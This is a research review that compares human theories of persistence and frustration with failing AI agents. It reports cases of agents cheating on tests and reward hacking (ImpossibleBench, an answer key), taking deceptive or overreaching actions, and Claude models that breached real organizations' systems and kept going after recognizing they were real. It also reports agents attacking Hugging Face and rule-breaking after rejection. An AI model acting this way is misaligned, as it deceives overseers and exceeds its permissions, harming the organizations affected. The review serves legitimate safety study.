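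### Training that rewards finishing

Copying explains repetition better than it explains cheating. An agent can't copy a shortcut that never appeared in its context, but it may have learned to look for shortcuts during reinforcement learning. That is also the main alternative to the imitation hypothesis. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that an agent doing this is often doing exactly what its reward specifies, and that the fault lies in the gap between the specification and what the designers wanted.

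*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on Xiaomi's models of that name, describes one way this happens. Agents training to repair software sometimes found a published fix for the bug and used it to write their own. Because the tests passed, training could reward the shortcut and make it more common, and scores could rise without the agents getting better at repairing software.

Rewards can also discourage an agent from stopping. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for reporting that the task is impossible. A shortcut that works only one time in ten still earns 0.1 on average, so training would favour trying it. With a penalty of 0.2 for each failed shortcut, the average would fall to −0.08 and the honest report would be the better choice. An agent trained without such a penalty might try one shortcut after another on a hopeless task. This would look like the sunk cost fallacy, although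 the agent's past effort plays no part in the calculation.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether models take shortcuts when no honest solution exists. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions, told the models to follow the descriptions, and counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in a set of realistic software repairs whose tests contradicted each other.

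In the same experiment, the models' average cheating rate was 33% when they could submit only once and 38% when they could submit repeatedly and learn which tests had failed. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on a run of rejected submissions. The 33% figure may still include some reactions to failure, because an agent with tools could have run the tests itself before submitting.

The instructions mattered much more. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks under loose instructions and in 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the loose instructions, it may have taken the tests as the real requirement. On the software repairs, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand the task to a person, though this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These results fit a model trained to deliver something that passes, but they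 don't rule out a human-like reaction, since a frustrated person might also stop cheating if offered an honest way out.

All of those models date from 2025, but the pattern has persisted. In 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to have done so. Overreaching here means knowingly going beyond what the user had allowed. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

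The misconduct served the assigned task, as one would expect if training had rewarded finishing. Anger and despair would sometimes lead to acts that don't help the task or even hinder it. But METR drew its cases from companies' public and private reports and from cheating in its own tests, so "routinely" is a judgement about a collection of incidents, not a measured rate. METR also didn't compare hard tasks with matched easy ones that offered the same shortcuts. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to do so mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, after many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake.

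### Sound reasoning from a false belief

An agent can also do something drastic because of a false belief, meaning only that its later reasoning treats a false claim as true. In the vending-machine test, the agent's first error was to treat a delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived. Much of what it did next would have made some sense if they had.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes more serious cases. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic concluded that the models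 mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

One of the models, Mythos 5, kept looking for ways around one obstacle after another, going to lengths that Anthropic thinks would have alerted a person. Its reasoning suggests that it continued because it believed it was in a simulation, though someone reading only its actions could call this escalation of commitment. Early on, it recognized that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. From then on it interpreted new events to fit this belief, treating outside computers that responded to its actions as scripted parts of the exercise.

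A calm reasoner could make the same mistake if it began with enough confidence. Suppose an agent's instructions lead it to put the odds at 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation. If it then sees something 50 times more likely in the real world than in a simulation, the odds fall only to about 20 to 1, so it should still be about 95% sure that it is in a simulation. Security exercises often include realistic details on purpose, which further weakens such evidence.

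The three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to, as the false-belief explanation predicts. Opus 4.7 fits that explanation less well. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognized that it had reached a real company's system, but carried on each time. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's account of the incident mentions such reasoning in only two of the runs. A learned tendency to finish the task may better explain the other two.

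Anthropic has an interest in blaming a configuration error, and it arranged for METR to discuss an outside review. It also warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Still, the false instruction that misled the models was written down, so at least the source of their belief isn't a guess.

### Separating these explanations from the human ones

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Sunk-cost theories predict that past spending matters, the frustration-aggression hypothesis that unfair obstacles do, and learned helplessness that a lack of control does. None of the explanations in the table gives these factors an independent role.

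| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Whether the wording of earlier actions is in the context | Whether those actions failed or succeeded |
| Reward for finishing | Whether a shortcut would count as success | Whether the obstacle was fair |
| False belief | Convincing evidence that the belief is wrong | How much work the agent has already done |

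Many observations fit both kinds of explanation, including Gemma's use of the forbidden answer key and the slower switching by agents with dead-end histories. But one detail of the dead-end experiments favours copying. Claude Opus 5 seems to have stayed on the wrong path when the earlier work looked like a transcript but not when it looked like a summary. Concern for past effort would not explain that difference, because both versions described the same ten steps.

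The failure of o3-mini, which stopped writing usable tool calls in the vending-machine test, is easier to explain without human-like motives. Nothing in its messages would have helped it finish, and no theory of frustration explains why it would lose the format of a command but keep the rest. A model that uses its last message as a template for the next one would fail this way, although nobody has tested whether that happened here.

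Claude 3.5 Haiku's letters to its supplier probably need more than one explanation. Its mistaken belief that the goods had not arrived accounts for the first complaint, and a person with the same belief might well have written the same letter. Copying could account for the later letters, since each one added another complaint to the context. But simple copying would have repeated the first deadline, and Haiku kept shortening it. A model can also continue a trend, so the first few cuts may have led to the rest. Gumaan's measurements cover only exact repetition, so they can't test this. The false belief doesn't explain the one-second deadline, because even a supplier who had kept the money could not have met it. The story of an increasingly furious customer remains the better explanation for that deadline.

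## Where do the human theories stop fitting agents?

Each human theory of failure assumes certain things about its subjects. Staw's students had a decision of their own to defend, and the dogs in the helplessness experiments could remember the shocks a day later. An agent meets some of these conditions through the text in its context and barely meets others.

| What the theory needs | What the theory explains | Does an agent have it? |
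|---|---|---|
| A personal stake and a reputation to protect | Persisting to justify an earlier decision | Mostly as a description: the prompt can give the agent a job to lose, but nothing happens to the model if it loses that job. |
| Unpleasant arousal | Hostile aggression after frustration | Perhaps in part: some models have internal patterns that track failure, but they have no body that stays agitated. |
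| An expected reward withheld | Frustration | Largely: the context can state a goal and show progress towards it, so a setback can contradict what the model predicted. |
| Experience that outcomes cannot be controlled | Learned helplessness | Yes, within a run: the context can record many actions that made no difference. |
| Memory that outlasts the episode | Lasting helplessness | Not by default: the agent starts each run afresh unless the harness saves notes or developers train the model on earlier runs. |

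### Stand-ins for the human conditions

Self-justification fits agents worst because a model has no firm link to the decision it would be defending. A developer could swap in a different model halfway through a run, and the new one would read the earlier choices, written in the first person, as its own. This may be why agents left a dead end about as readily whether the notes described the earlier work as their own or as another assistant's. A prompt can still tell a model that its job depends on its judgement, as Barkett and colleagues told o4-mini, and the model may write as if it does.

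An agent can have a reputation in a plainer sense. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, had a name, a blog and a public record of proposals, and other projects could refuse its work because of that record. This reputation would affect the agent's behaviour only if something in its context drew attention to it.

In Berkowitz's account, aggression depends on unpleasant feeling, which in people involves the body. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into situations in which a model gives advice, and dropped statements such as "I sweat when anxious", which have no equivalent in advice. An internal pattern that tracks failure may serve some of the same functions as arousal, but it changes differently over time. An angry person usually calms down after an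 hour alone, while an agent left idle for an hour then reads the same context. Changing the subject, however, almost removed the frustration from Gemma's replies.

An agent can more easily expect a reward and not get it, although "reward" is confusing here because reinforcement learning gives rewards during training, and an agent at work normally receives none. It does have a goal and probably some estimate of how well it is doing. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who used reinforcement learning to train language models on a maze with no emotional content. The training drew on a direction that already existed in the models' internal activity. Steering the models along that direction changed their confidence, the sentiment of their replies, and how often they backtracked or refused harmless requests.

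A model that represents itself as failing might then cheat, give up or become apprehensive, as Jhaveri and colleagues point out, so we can't predict what it will do from that representation alone. An experimenter could at least test whether expectations matter by telling one agent that a step usually works and another that it usually fails, then making the step fail for both. On Berkowitz's account, the agent that expected success should show more hostility.

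Agents come closer to meeting the conditions for learned helplessness than those for sunk costs or frustration, because a context can easily hold forty actions that made no difference. The record may not need to be true, since agents slowed down when given histories of dead-end searches they had never made. People can also react to what they are told. Hiroto's participants escaped the noise less often after hearing that the task depended on chance.

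The bigger difference is what an agent does by default. A dog that gave up could lie still, but a language model always produces some text, and a harness may then tell it to continue, as in *Vending-Bench*. The 2016 theory treats passivity as the default response, which has no obvious counterpart in an agent. Researchers have also tested working agents less for learned helplessness than for self-justification, even though agents hardly meet the conditions for self-justification.

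Unlike a person, an agent may have a word-for-word record of every failed call in its current run. But it normally can't hold a grudge against a supplier from one run to the next, or stay discouraged for a week, as five of Seligman and Maier's dogs seemed to.

### Using questionnaires made for people

A psychological questionnaire is useful because people who agree with a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" tend to behave differently from people who don't. A score means little without other people's scores to compare it with. A language model may have learned what cautious people say without learning to act as they do, and it's unclear which population its scores should be compared with.

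The model has probably also read about the questionnaire. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values, moral beliefs and dark traits such as narcissism. The models matched statements to the trait each one measures with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When the researchers asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 to 2.2 for random answers on these five- and six-point scales.

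Han and colleagues report strong contamination in the two best-known questionnaires, but some of this may reflect ordinary understanding rather than memorization. Anyone who knows what "extraversion" means could guess that a statement about being reserved measures it. When the researchers gave models only a questionnaire's name and a statement's number and asked for the wording, the answers were on average about as similar to the original as a short definition of the trait was (0.31 compared with 0.32). GPT-5 probably did remember a good deal, since it supplied the missing key word in 79% of statements, about twice the average.

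A model that knows how answers are scored can present itself as calm or desperate on request. The study did not test whether models do this without being asked, or include scales for frustration or helplessness.

A more serious problem is that a model's answers may not predict its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models described their personalities consistently, but their descriptions did not consistently predict what they did in tasks. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch across 25 models, which often endorsed thinking before acting but then advised users to act impulsively.

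Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the choice of questionnaire was partly to blame, because the correlation between broad personality traits and particular acts rarely exceeds 0.20 even in people. They therefore also asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully the models meant to turn over cards in a risky game. In people, intentions like these correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

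When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (here, going along with a group). Personality scores predicted almost nothing. On a fourth test, of implicit bias, models that stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers.

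Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations, and nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive link between stated intentions and behaviour. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models stated fairly similar intentions in both setups, but how sycophantic they were in one was unrelated to how sycophantic they were in the other. Stated intentions seem to have predicted behaviour within a single conversation because they were in the context and the model acted in line with them. The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so some tendencies may not depend on the conversation.

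Asking a failing agent how it feels could change what it does, because an answer such as "very frustrated" becomes part of the text it reads before its next action. Jhaveri and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their mood questionnaire to a copy of each conversation, so Gemma's answers never entered the original.

The researchers had a second model rate how frustrated Gemma's replies sounded. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with a separate model-assisted review, but the researchers had not yet compared them with a human judge's. This agreement shows that the replies sound frustrated to different raters, but not that the tone reflects anything else about the model.

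### Can anyone check a measure of an AI's welfare?

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit* that researchers have no way to check such measures. This paper is separate from Xiao and Yu's on dead-end histories. "Welfare" here means how well or badly things go for the AI itself, and "bullshit" is used in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. They take no position on whether an AI could have experiences that matter morally.

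They start from the fact that developers shape both the AI and the signs that supposedly reveal its welfare. Ordinary training can make a model use more or less distressed language, which researchers might treat as a sign of suffering. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on about 600 question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. Its preferences then changed on 20 topics that the training had not mentioned, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts.

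Other measures face similar pressure, but events eventually expose their errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection program that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and a lawsuit forced changes to it. According to Xiao and colleagues, a faulty welfare score has no such consequences, so the error can go unnoticed. They conclude that regulators and companies should not use welfare scores to decide whether to release a model.

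Psychologists can't observe chronic pain directly either, so they rely on agreement between independent measures. Xiao and colleagues accept this method for people because a coached patient can't make hormones, brain activity and behaviour all give the same false result. They think agreement is much weaker evidence for a model, because training can make several measures of it do so.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety optimized images that look like noise to people but dramatically changed what models said about themselves, the sentiment of their responses and their behaviour on later tasks. Someone can therefore manipulate all three measures at once, but this doesn't show that the measures are meaningless, since drugs can also change a person's real mood along with their speech and behaviour.

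Jhaveri and colleagues reply to Xiao and colleagues by making a smaller claim. They use "functional welfare" for welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with how well the model represents itself as doing. Because they define such a state by what it explains, they need to show only that referring to it helps predict behaviour, not that the model feels anything. They would say that training had changed the state if the model's language, internal activity and conduct all changed together, but that there had been no such state if training removed the frustrated language and changed nothing else.

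They propose three tests of such a state, and Gemma's results were mixed. One test is whether independent measures agree. Rejection pushed all the measures towards distress, but the frustration probe peaked on ordinary requests, the mood questionnaire with the critic who kept changing demands, and the desperation probe with the user in crisis.

The state should also predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The probes predicted rule-breaking, though only in conversations that also involved rejection.

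Finally, if training is meant to change the state, the trained model should differ from the original even when both continue the same conversation. Gemma passed this test, as one further-trained version broke rules 16.3 percentage points less often than the original after identical rejections. But the trained versions also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement had little to do with rejection.

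I think the reply succeeds for safety purposes. Xiao and colleagues want restrictions on AI to rest on harms that outsiders can verify, and outsiders can verify whether an agent opened a forbidden file. But predicting rule-breaking doesn't show that "frustration" is the right name for the state, since a calm estimate that honest attempts are failing would predict it too. For the name to fit, the state should also predict reactions distinctive of frustration in people, such as a stronger reaction to arbitrary refusals or a willingness to harm the person responsible. There isn't yet clear evidence of either in models that researchers haven't steered.

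### Why tone misleads in both directions

People find it hard to control their voices and faces, so their tone is some evidence of how they feel. An agent's tone consists of its words, which post-training shapes directly. An agent can therefore sound distressed without doing any harm, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did before it restocked its machine. The probes predicted Gemma's rule-breaking, but its tone did not. Jhaveri and colleagues also list METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as evidence of distress only in the agents' words, with no demonstrated effect on their actions.

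Agents can also misbehave while writing calmly. Gemma did this when it opened the answer key, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some of its cheating under steering. Gemma broke rules about half the time even without any rejection, so a monitor that checks only for distressed language would probably miss much of this misconduct.

In a more direct comparison, Jhaveri and colleagues trained one version of Gemma on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, rewritten in a calm tone, and another on the same kind of solutions in a neutral tone. After identical rejections, the calm-tone version sounded 1.47 points less frustrated than the original model on the ten-point scale, and the neutral-tone version 0.68 points less. But rule-breaking fell by similar amounts, 18.5 and 16.3 percentage points, so the version that sounded much calmer behaved only slightly better.

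Distressed language may still be a useful warning of poor work. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma did worse on tasks that caused it distress.

### How much of the pattern is in the observer?

People who describe an agent's behaviour may see a human pattern because they expect one. In *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of agents people expect to honour sunk costs. In their first experiment, 90 people in the United States read about Pax, who had collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy and one hard to get, and could keep only one. They predicted which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a six-year-old, a baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot.

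Participants expected the adult, the child and the robot to favour the rock that had been hard to get, but not the baby or the animals. They expected this of the robot even though they strongly denied that a robot could feel regret or frustration. Their predictions correlated more strongly with whether they thought an agent could see actions as wasteful (an average correlation of 0.46) than with whether they thought it could feel frustrated (0.32).

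In a second experiment, with 220 people, participants did not expect the robot to show the bias, though they still thought it more likely to do so than a baby or a chicken. In another experiment, people thought robots as likely as adults to show the bias, and in yet another, they thought chickens more likely to show it than robots. Howard and colleagues attribute some of these differences to problems with their methods.

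People therefore don't consistently expect machines to honour sunk costs, but some will expect it before the machine has done anything. Those people may then see the bias in any log where an agent keeps searching the wrong documents. Observers can also be wrong about people. The participants expected a six-year-old to show the bias, but in similar studies, children aged four to seven did not expect sunk costs to affect anyone's choices.

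The study is a limited guide to how people see failing agents because its robot was imaginary and had already finished collecting its rocks. Howard and colleagues warn that people might make different judgments about whether an agent will persist with an unfinished goal, which is the question that matters for a failing agent.

Observers' expectations also can't explain the results of experiments that count what agents do. Qwen3-Next found the right documents far less often after a dead-end history than after a neutral one. Expectations could more easily explain an untested label, such as Sun and colleagues' "learned helplessness".

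Howard and colleagues also point out that most studies of sunk costs ask people to predict what they would do in an imagined situation. Some researchers have found the bias unreliable or even reversed when people make real decisions. People predict their own behaviour in imagined situations using the same general understanding of minds that they use to predict what others will do. A model may also be using such an understanding when it answers the airline question, so a match between its answers and people's may only show that they have similar expectations about human behaviour.

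An experiment could measure how much observers contribute to the impression that an agent is stubborn. All readers would see the same log of an agent that is slow to leave a dead end, but half would read that the agent had done the earlier work itself, and half that it had taken over from another agent. Any difference in how stubborn the agent seemed would come from the readers.

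## Do remedies that work on people work on agents?

If an agent fails for the same reason as a person, a remedy that removes the reason should help both. Trying the remedy on both is therefore a better test of whether they share a cause than observing that they behave alike. A remedy that works doesn't prove what the cause was, though. A strict diet controls phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that diet does not cause. But if a remedy aimed at a particular cause fails, that cause becomes less likely.

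### What reduces escalation in people

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to get people to respond to evidence that a course of action was failing. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result. Lowering the threat and judging the process both fit Staw's theory of self-justification, because people who won't suffer for a bad result have less to defend.

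Later experimenters could not reproduce the effect of judging the process, either when they copied the original materials as closely as possible or when they tried again with a stronger manipulation and more participants. Targets set in advance also have a mixed record. In a study of failing new products, managers gained little from committing to a stopping rule they had set, and they tended to read information as more favourable than it was.

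People also sometimes stop too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, proposed that they set a mental budget for each kind of expense and track spending against it. Someone who has used up her repair budget for the month might refuse a $20 repair that would save her $50. Heath found support for this in an experiment with real money. According to Fennema's (2008) summary, students sometimes stopped an investment even when its future benefits exceeded its future costs. A budget therefore limits escalation but also prevents some good investments.

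Replacing the decision-maker is the remedy that follows most directly from the self-justification explanation, because a newcomer has no earlier choice to defend. *Vicarious entrapment* cites studies from 1976 to 1988 in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation, and Staw and two colleagues concluded from banking data that turnover among top managers reduced it too. But Dunegan and two co-authors tested the idea in a working organization and found only conditional support.

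*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers a reason for the uneven results. In its two experiments, people who had not made the first choice but preferred it reinvested about as much as people who had made it. Once the researchers controlled for preferences, responsibility for the first choice had no further effect. On this account, a new manager helps only if she disagrees with the old manager's choice.

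### Restarting an agent and rewording its record

Restarting an agent with a clean context is like bringing in a new manager, except that the same model, with the same tendencies, takes over. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks with six versions of the harness. The table shows how many tasks the model solved and how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure.

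| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Exact repeats among failed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message (the standard method) | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the attempt, as in a clean restart | 33% | 80% |
| Kept both, but blocked the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% |
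| Replaced the call and blocked it | 33% | 7% |

The clean restart led to by far the most repetition. The model always chose the most likely next token, so when the harness deleted a failed attempt, the model received the same text as before and made the same mistake. An agent that chooses tokens with some randomness would vary more, so the 80% figure applies only to agents that always choose the most likely one. Still, the work of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gives reason to expect the same result from a newcomer who shares the old manager's preferences.

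Replacing the failed call with a description targets the copying. Across the six models, this removed 76% of the rise in the failed call's log-probability. When Gumaan reduced the description to a bare note that the attempt had failed, the note worked at least as well. This is hard to explain as a reaction to failure, because the note still reported the failure but left out the call and any explanation of what went wrong.

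The instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of a repeat (+0.07 nats, with an interval that includes zero). In the office runs, the drop from 31% to 24% could easily be chance. The agent still solved 14 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it, and Gumaan could not identify the reason. None of the remedies that clearly reduced repetition helped the agent solve more tasks. Breaking a loop gives an agent more chances to try something else, but a model this weak often wastes them.

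These results come from very small models, but the remedy might also help larger ones. Claude Opus 5 seems to have left Xiao and Yu's dead ends more reliably when given a summary than when given a transcript.

### Asking another model when to stop

A developer can also leave the agent in place and have a second model watch it. Closer monitoring has reduced escalation in at least one experiment on people. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested monitoring by a second model on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and worked by typing commands into a terminal.

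The harness consulted an adviser after two failed commands in a row, after a repeated command or output, and every ten steps. The adviser could have the agent continue, investigate or recover, or it could abandon the run. When the agent tried to finish, the adviser could accept or have it check its work. The main adviser was Jev 1.13, a cheap model that picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. Vats compared it with fixed rules, a small language model, no adviser at all, and a placebo that chose options at random, in the same proportions as Jev had during development.

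Each version made three attempts at each of 21 tasks. Jev raised the cost per attempt by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 36%), but the agent passed 73.0% of the time with or without it. With the placebo, the agent passed 71.4% of the time and cost no more than with no adviser. Because there were so few tasks, the pass rate with Jev could have been anywhere from about 11 points lower to 13 points higher than without it, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect on success.

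Jev's judgements were informative but too pessimistic. It scored 0.78 on a measure of how well it ranked runs that would pass above runs that would fail, where 0.5 is chance. When Vats replayed 53 requests to finish, Jev would have called for another check on 29, although 23 of those 29 runs had already succeeded.

No adviser abandoned a run, although abandoning was the only option designed to save money. On one task that no version solved, all 15 attempts ran until they hit a time or spending limit. The fixed rules would have abandoned a run after four failed commands in a row once the agent had used 40% of its steps, but evidently no run met that condition when the harness consulted them. A hopeless run may contain many commands that work but make no progress, and a stopping rule that counts errors won't end it.

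Jev and the small language model had done none of the work and had no earlier choice to defend, yet they also kept hopeless runs going. So failing to quit doesn't require self-justification. The advisers may have been unable to recognize a hopeless run, since Jev's probability of abandoning was barely higher for runs that failed than for runs that passed.

The harness also enforced a spending cap of $1.00 per attempt, which works like one of Heath's budgets. In Vats's preliminary runs, the most expensive success cost $0.48 and the most expensive run of any kind cost $0.98. A cap of $0.50 would have kept all of those successes and cut some of the waste. On a new task, though, the same cap might stop an agent just before it succeeded, which is the mistake Heath found in people.

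### Reassurance and calm histories

The closest test of making failure less threatening used Gemma 3 27B, which expresses frustration when its answers are repeatedly rejected. Soligo and colleagues told the model at the start that it was naturally calm, and added reassurance to each rejection, such as "both are wins", meaning that solving the puzzle and proving it impossible both counted as success. In three-turn conversations, this lowered its average frustration from 4.3 to 2 on the ten-point scale. But 10.5% of its replies still showed strong negative emotion, a higher rate than any non-Google model had without reassurance.

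Shah, in *Gemma Gets Help* (2026), extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma it could write a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By the end, Gemma had written the command in 49% of conversations about maths puzzles and 36% of conversations about ordinary user requests. Gemma almost never wrote the command when the user accepted its answers. The prompt had suggested frustration as a reason to quit, so the test may partly measure how readily Gemma follows a suggestion.

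When Shah had the user say "Great effort! You're getting closer!" while still rejecting the answer, Gemma deleted itself about a quarter as often on the maths puzzles. But among conversations that lasted all 20 turns, Gemma was more frustrated on average in those with encouragement than in those with neutral rejections. Shah suspects that encouragement bottles up frustration until it breaks out. A simpler explanation is that about half of the conversations with neutral rejections ended in self-deletion, and these were probably the ones where Gemma was most frustrated. Encouragement kept more such conversations going, which would raise the average even if Gemma didn't become more frustrated in any of them.

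Insults such as "Are you stupid?" did not make Gemma more frustrated than neutral rejection did. When insulted, Gemma blamed the user more and itself less, and its frustration levelled off earlier. In people, arbitrary or unfair treatment tends to increase hostility, and Gemma's complaints about the user resemble that. But the judge scored frustration, not hostility, so we can't tell from this result whether hostility rose.

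Shah also tested whether Gemma's own despairing messages were sustaining its frustration. In conversations where Gemma was already highly frustrated, he rewrote all of its earlier replies in a calm tone and then resumed the rejections. Its frustration was high again within five to seven turns. Replacing the despair with positive self-talk failed in the same way. Gemma had first become frustrated within five or ten turns, so the rewriting seems to have returned it to an earlier state without changing how it responded to rejection.

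Gumaan found nearly the opposite. Removing the wording of a failed call removed most of the tendency to repeat it, while removing the wording of Gemma's frustration only delayed its return. Copying can therefore explain much of the repetition in small models, but it can't be the main source of Gemma's frustration.

### Training the reaction away

Training improves Gemma's tone much more than reassurance does. Soligo and colleagues first trained Gemma to imitate 650 calm answers, which did not help. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Training on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same number puzzle, cut the share of replies with strong negative emotion from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions and ordinary requests, and scores on tests of mathematics,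 science and reasoning did not fall.

The training was better at preventing Gemma's outbursts than at stopping them once they had started. When the researchers gave the trained model the beginning of an extremely distressed answer, 38% of its continuations still showed strong negative emotion.

Soligo and colleagues also checked whether they had only taught the model to hide its distress. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones most directly determine its words. Training only layers 40 and above had little effect, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. Signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell. This suggests that the training changed more than the choice of words, although the researchers didn't measure whether the model broke fewer rules.

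Shah used consistency training, in which a model learns to give the same answer with and without distracting pressure. He kept the long record of rejections before each of 1,868 frustrated replies and trained Gemma to respond with a calm answer instead, usually one it had given to the same question without rejections. Self-deletion fell from 49% to 0% on maths puzzles and from 36% to 1.6% on ordinary requests. Gemma also refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, up from 49%.

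A model trained to answer as if nobody had rejected its earlier attempts may also learn to ignore valid corrections. In Shah's example, the trained model calmly gives the right answer to a simple puzzle after 13 rejections, so it was right to ignore the user. He doesn't report a test with valid corrections. The trained model did become easier to mislead with a distracting argument, by 14.4 points on one measure. Shah attributes this to a greater willingness to engage with other views.

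Jhaveri and colleagues did test error correction, along with rule-breaking. They trained five new versions of Gemma. Three learned from the model's own correct maths solutions, rewritten in a calm or neutral tone, and two of those also practised finding and fixing planted errors. A fourth learned to play a joyful character, and a fifth learned from synthetic documents that present failure in a better light. The table shows how each version differs from the original model, in percentage points. The middle column shows the change in how much rejection increases rule-breaking, which was 15.5 points in the original.

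| Further training | Rule-breaking after seven rejections | Extra rule-breaking caused by rejection | Planted errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with error practice | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions, with error practice | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

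Every version broke fewer rules and sounded less frustrated after rejection. The first three mostly became better behaved in general, and the change in the extra rule-breaking caused by rejection was not statistically significant. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure reduced that extra rule-breaking, and both made the model worse at repairing errors.

The model trained on documents about failure flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing repair, compared with 10% for the original, yet it fixed fewer real errors. Its judgement may simply have become worse. Another explanation is that rejection gives a model useful information, which it stops using when it stops reacting to rejection, but this doesn't fit well with the increase in false alarms. Jhaveri and colleagues trained each of these two versions only once, so the link between rejection and error correction needs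 more evidence.

The error practice loosely resembles the forced responses that cured passive dogs, since both give the subject experience of actions that work. The practice improved Gemma's repairs when combined with calm solutions, but neither version of Gemma that had the practice showed a clear drop in the extra rule-breaking caused by rejection. This is slight evidence against helplessness as an explanation of the rule-breaking, although the practice concerned arithmetic and was not designed to treat the effects of rejection.

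### Which remedies carry over?

Of the remedies that work on people, making failure less threatening carries over best to agents, though only in part. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated much less when it could hand a task to a person. But the remedy probably works differently in agents. In Staw's theory, it relieves people of the need to justify themselves, and the agents tested so far show no sign of that need. Telling an agent that proving a puzzle impossible counts as a win gives it a new goal it can reach, and that alone could change what it does.

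A new decision-maker should help an agent only if it brings something different, such as another model, a different prompt or a useful description of what has failed. The same seems to be true of people, which makes this remedy the closest match between people and agents. Stopping rules have not been tested fairly, because the advisers never used theirs.

The remedies with the largest effects on agents have no real equivalent for people. A developer can remove the wording of an agent's last proposal from its context, or train a model to reply more calmly with 280 pairs of sample replies, but nobody can do either to a human manager. The success of these remedies suggests that much of the behaviour depends on the context and on how developers trained the model. It also shows that different breakdowns need different remedies. Blocking repeated calls will not make Gemma's replies calmer, and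 an agent trained to stay calm may still keep sending the same failed command.
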